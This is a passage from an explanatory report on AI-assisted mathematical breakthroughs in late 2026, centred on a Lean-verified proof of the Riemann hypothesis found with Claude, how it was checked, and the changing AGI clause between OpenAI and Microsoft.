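Goertzel's complaint became harder to defend that autumn, at least in mathematics. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI claimed that such a flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite within a finite time.

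The AGI Society notes that this proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called more capable than Astra. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The Society argues that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has all of them. Independent mathematicians had not yet examined the proof when the Society wrote.

The best-verified result came from Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on its staff, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every non-trivial zero of a function called the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. Its importance comes from prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x can be wrong by at most

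√x · ln x / 8π

for all but small x. Up to a trillion (10^12) there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula's error cannot exceed about 1.1 million.

Alpöge released a four-page note and roughly 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. No person could check that much text, but Lean's checker relies on a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel independently in several languages, so an error in one version is unlikely to occur in the others.

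The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a shared library of formal mathematics, endorsed a joint statement the next day. It certifies "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem's statement had to be checked because a valid proof could prove something easier than the original problem. The library contained a definition of the hypothesis before Alpöge's release, and his theorem matched it exactly.

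Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks of the proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, but not the still broader conjectures. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

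The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it recognizes a solution. The listing is no reason to doubt the proof.

It is less certain how much of the work was Claude's, because the Lean files record the argument but not who thought of each step. Alpöge says he steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He credits Claude with a specific idea, setting the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a limited command of some of the mathematics. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so independent evidence about the division of labour would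 be valuable. But his admission that he doesn't fully understand the proof makes it hard to regard Claude as a mere assistant.

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and got a lesser result about the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague did so, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

The proof's length also shows how far correctness can run ahead of understanding. Mathematicians compare formal proofs with ordinary ones by the "de Bruijn factor", which Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, defines as the length of the computer proof divided by that of the human one. Nobody could calculate it for Alpöge's proof in November, because there was no complete human version. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.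 VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that this version has passed several independent checks as well, and it describes other results from the same month:

| Result | Systems and people | State of checking in late November |
|---|---|---|
| VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different | Claude and an OpenAI system, in separate proofs | Lean accepted both, but only AI readers had judged whether Anthropic's formal statements match the conjecture |
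| A step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | Astra did most of the detailed proof; the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy | Partly in Lean; Craig calls it an answer more in principle than in practice |
| A quantum theory of gravity without matter | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford and OpenAI, working with Astra | Unverified and contested |

The results are hardest to assess where no program can check them. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but physicists need experiments to determine whether a theory of gravity describes the world.

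The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI has the depth AGI requires, but weak evidence that it has the breadth. It plausibly reaches the top tier in the *Nature* comment, which Chen and colleagues had not claimed for any model nine months earlier, and it undermines the idea that language models can only recombine what they have read. But it would not raise the cognitive score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, who had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. It is also weak evidence about Astra, because Claude helped to find the proof. People who thought in September that AI lacked general ability because it could not remember last week's work or run an unfamiliar kitchen had no reason to change their minds in November.

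### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have had financial consequences in the billions of dollars. Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received rights to its technology, except for AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore have cut off the company's largest investor from its best models. OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold and Microsoft from a high one, which may explain why they reportedly settled on a financial threshold, the $100 billion in profits mentioned earlier.

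OpenAI and Microsoft replaced these terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Press reports put that share at 20%, which would be $4 billion a year at the $20 billion annual rate OpenAI's revenue had reached by the end of 2025. The public announcement did not say which of the competing definitions of AGI the panel would use.

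The panel soon lost most of its importance. In April 2026 the companies announced another revision, under which OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, neither the payments nor the licence still depended on whether AGI had arrived.
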